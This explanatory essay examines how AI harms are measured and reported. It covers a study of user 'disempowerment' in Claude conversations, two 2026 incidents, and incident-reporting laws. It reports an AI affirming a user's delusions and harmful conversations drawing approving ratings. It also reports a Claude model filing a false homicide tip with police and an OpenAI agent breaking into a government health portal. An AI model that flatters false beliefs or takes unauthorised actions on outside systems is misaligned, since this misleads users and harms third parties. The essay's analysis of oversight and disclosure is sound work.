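In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) used Clio to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", a harm in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that go against their values. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed a user's belief that government agents were stalking them, or wrote every message a user sent to a romantic interest.

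A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, most of the ratings measure the potential for harm. The researchers counted actual harm only where the conversation contained signs of it, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

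| Finding | Share of conversations | Number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | About 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | About 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | About 270 |
| Severely vulnerable user | About 1 in 300 | About 5,000 |

Rates varied greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Software made up around 40% of all conversations, so an overall average mostly reflects people at little risk.

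In the validation, Opus's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that Opus identifies severe cases well, because a judge that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level on everything except the severe cases. If Opus wrongly rated 0.05% of harmless conversations as severe, these false alarms would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The first filter also caused some undercounting, because it lost slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

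Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably a lower bound, since people may never return to the chat to describe what happened. That is plausible, but false alarms could still make the counts too high. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating the rates as precise.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of harm. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Conversations with signs of regretted actions got a much smaller share.

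People who believed what Claude told them had little reason to give it a low rating, as when someone believes a wrong savings limit. But the ratings cover whole conversations, and the study can't show whether the same people would have preferred a different answer.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. One possibility is that as models make fewer basic mistakes, people leave fewer ratings about them, which would make other problems a larger share of the ratings.

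### Two failures that took months to report

Two cases from 2026 show how long it can take to discover and report a failure that affects an outside organisation. In both, companies were testing AI agents or using them internally, but the agents reached real websites.

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited "destructive" submissions but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned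 of it only when the company told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter prevented harm to the investigation, but it also kept detectives from seeing the tip and possibly noticing that something was wrong.

The second case began on 19 June, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days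 after the email. OpenAI told the agency it had no evidence of access to patients' records.

| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 18 July | 19 June |
| Company had found it | 28 September (72 days) | By 12 August (up to 54 days) |
| Company told the agency | 7 October (9 more days) | 10 September (at least 29 more days) |
| Public knew | 9 October | By 24 September |

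Police called the delay "unacceptable", and Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports similar criticism from Anthony Albanese. But the delays had different causes. In Philadelphia, nearly all the time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew for about a month before it told anyone affected. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened the Medicare delay but would have done little about the one in Philadelphia.

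### What incident databases can count

Public incident databases collect reports of harm from AI so that others can learn from them. The AI Incident Database, for example, accepts submissions and links news articles about the same event. The OECD's monitor finds incidents by automatically processing news.

The Philadelphia case shows the weakness of relying on news. For 81 days, neither the police nor the public knew that an AI had sent the tip, so no journalist could have written about it. A database built from news would have had no entry for it during that time, just as if nothing had gone wrong.

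After disclosure, duplicate reports make incidents hard to count. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) cover the same event as the three articles already mentioned, so counting articles would record one incident as five. Articles that all name the city are easy to match, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the affected organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A curator could easily enter an unnamed police department and the Philadelphia police as two incidents.

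Databases also count failures without recording how much each system is used. If one chatbot has ten entries and another has two, a reader cannot tell which is safer without knowing how many people use each and how hard each company looks for failures. A company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes the results will seem worse than one that never searches. The databases are better for showing what can go wrong than for measuring how often it does. They may also miss a gradual decline in answer quality, because it may never produce an event that a journalist can describe.

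### Would a slightly worse health chatbot have to be reported?

Suppose an update to a general-purpose chatbot raises the share of dangerous answers to health questions from 0.010% to 0.012%. With a million health conversations a day, that is 20 more dangerous answers daily. Four sets of rules might apply:

| Rules | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | This update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
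| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health | 15 days, or 10 for a death | No, because a general chatbot is not normally high-risk |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | No |
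| US medical-device rules | Manufacturers, among others | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Usually 30 days | No, unless the chatbot is a medical device |

Article 72 of the EU's act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. This monitoring could reveal a decline in performance before anyone is hurt, but Article 73 would require a report only if the provider found at least a reasonable likelihood that the system had led to serious harm.

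The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay makes little difference to this update because the chatbot is not in the high-risk category. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but this too requires a serious outcome, not just a worse average.

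The California law, in force since January 2026, targets catastrophes. Its critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through help with biological weapons or an AI acting outside human control. Bad advice about chest pain doesn't qualify, even if it eventually harms more than 50 people. New York's law has a similar focus.

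US device rules come closest to covering ordinary medical harm, but whether they apply depends on what the maker intends the product to do. Software sold to diagnose a disease is usually a device, while a chatbot that offers general information usually isn't. If this chatbot were a device, the maker would have to report any death or serious injury it may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Whether a rise of 0.002 percentage points is a malfunction would depend on the performance the maker had specified.

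The device reporting system was designed for events that someone can connect to a product. If an update makes a scan-reading classifier miss 15 tumours in every 100 instead of 10, each of the five extra cases looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. The cancer may be found a year later at another hospital, where nobody knows which software read the first scan. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that its device reports cannot establish how often a problem occurs, because many events go unreported and the reports do not include how often people use the device.

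The chatbot's operator might not know there was anything to report, because at these rates it would need to score about 4.3 million conversations with each version to detect the rise reliably.

### The case for wider reporting, and against it

Wider reporting can reveal patterns that no single organisation could see in its own records. Suppose ten hospitals use the same classifier and each normally records two dangerous misses a month. After an update, each records three. A single hospital would see three or more by chance in about a third of months, so it has little reason to worry. Together, the ten hospitals record 30 misses instead of the expected 20, and a total that high would occur by chance in only about 2% of months.

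Reports also let people protect themselves. Until someone told them, Philadelphia's police could not check for other false tips, and Services Australia could not fix the flaw in its portal. A duty to report makes it harder for a company to keep quiet about an embarrassing failure.

The main practical objection to a law requiring a report whenever a health score falls is the volume of reports. Suppose 1,000 products each have one harmless update a month. Chance alone would lower the score about half the time, producing about 500 useless notices a month. These could delay the response to real problems, and Services Australia has already taken a day and a half to notice a single email about a real breach. Requiring reports only for declines above a minimum size would reduce the number of useless notices, but it would also exclude small declines that affect many people.

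Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for failures. If the deadline to report starts only when a company becomes aware of a failure, the easiest way to comply is to remain unaware. Smaller companies may struggle with the cost of reporting, and detailed public reports can expose private conversations or security holes. Confidential reports to a regulator would prevent much of this exposure, but the public would have to trust the regulator.

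These objections apply more strongly to reporting every incident than to reporting rates. Every three months, a provider could publish the share of sampled health answers that reviewers judged dangerous, with the sample size and margin of error. This would add only four reports a year per product. A provider that had not reviewed its answers would have no figures to publish, and readers could see that they were missing. Providers might still choose easy samples or lenient reviewers, so an outside auditor would have to check some of the same conversations.

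Neither kind of report reaches the person who followed the bad advice. A chatbot's operator could message users whose conversations contained a known dangerous error, as carmakers write to the owners of faulty cars. The operator would have to keep the conversations and be able to link them to accounts, which systems such as Clio are designed to avoid in ordinary use.
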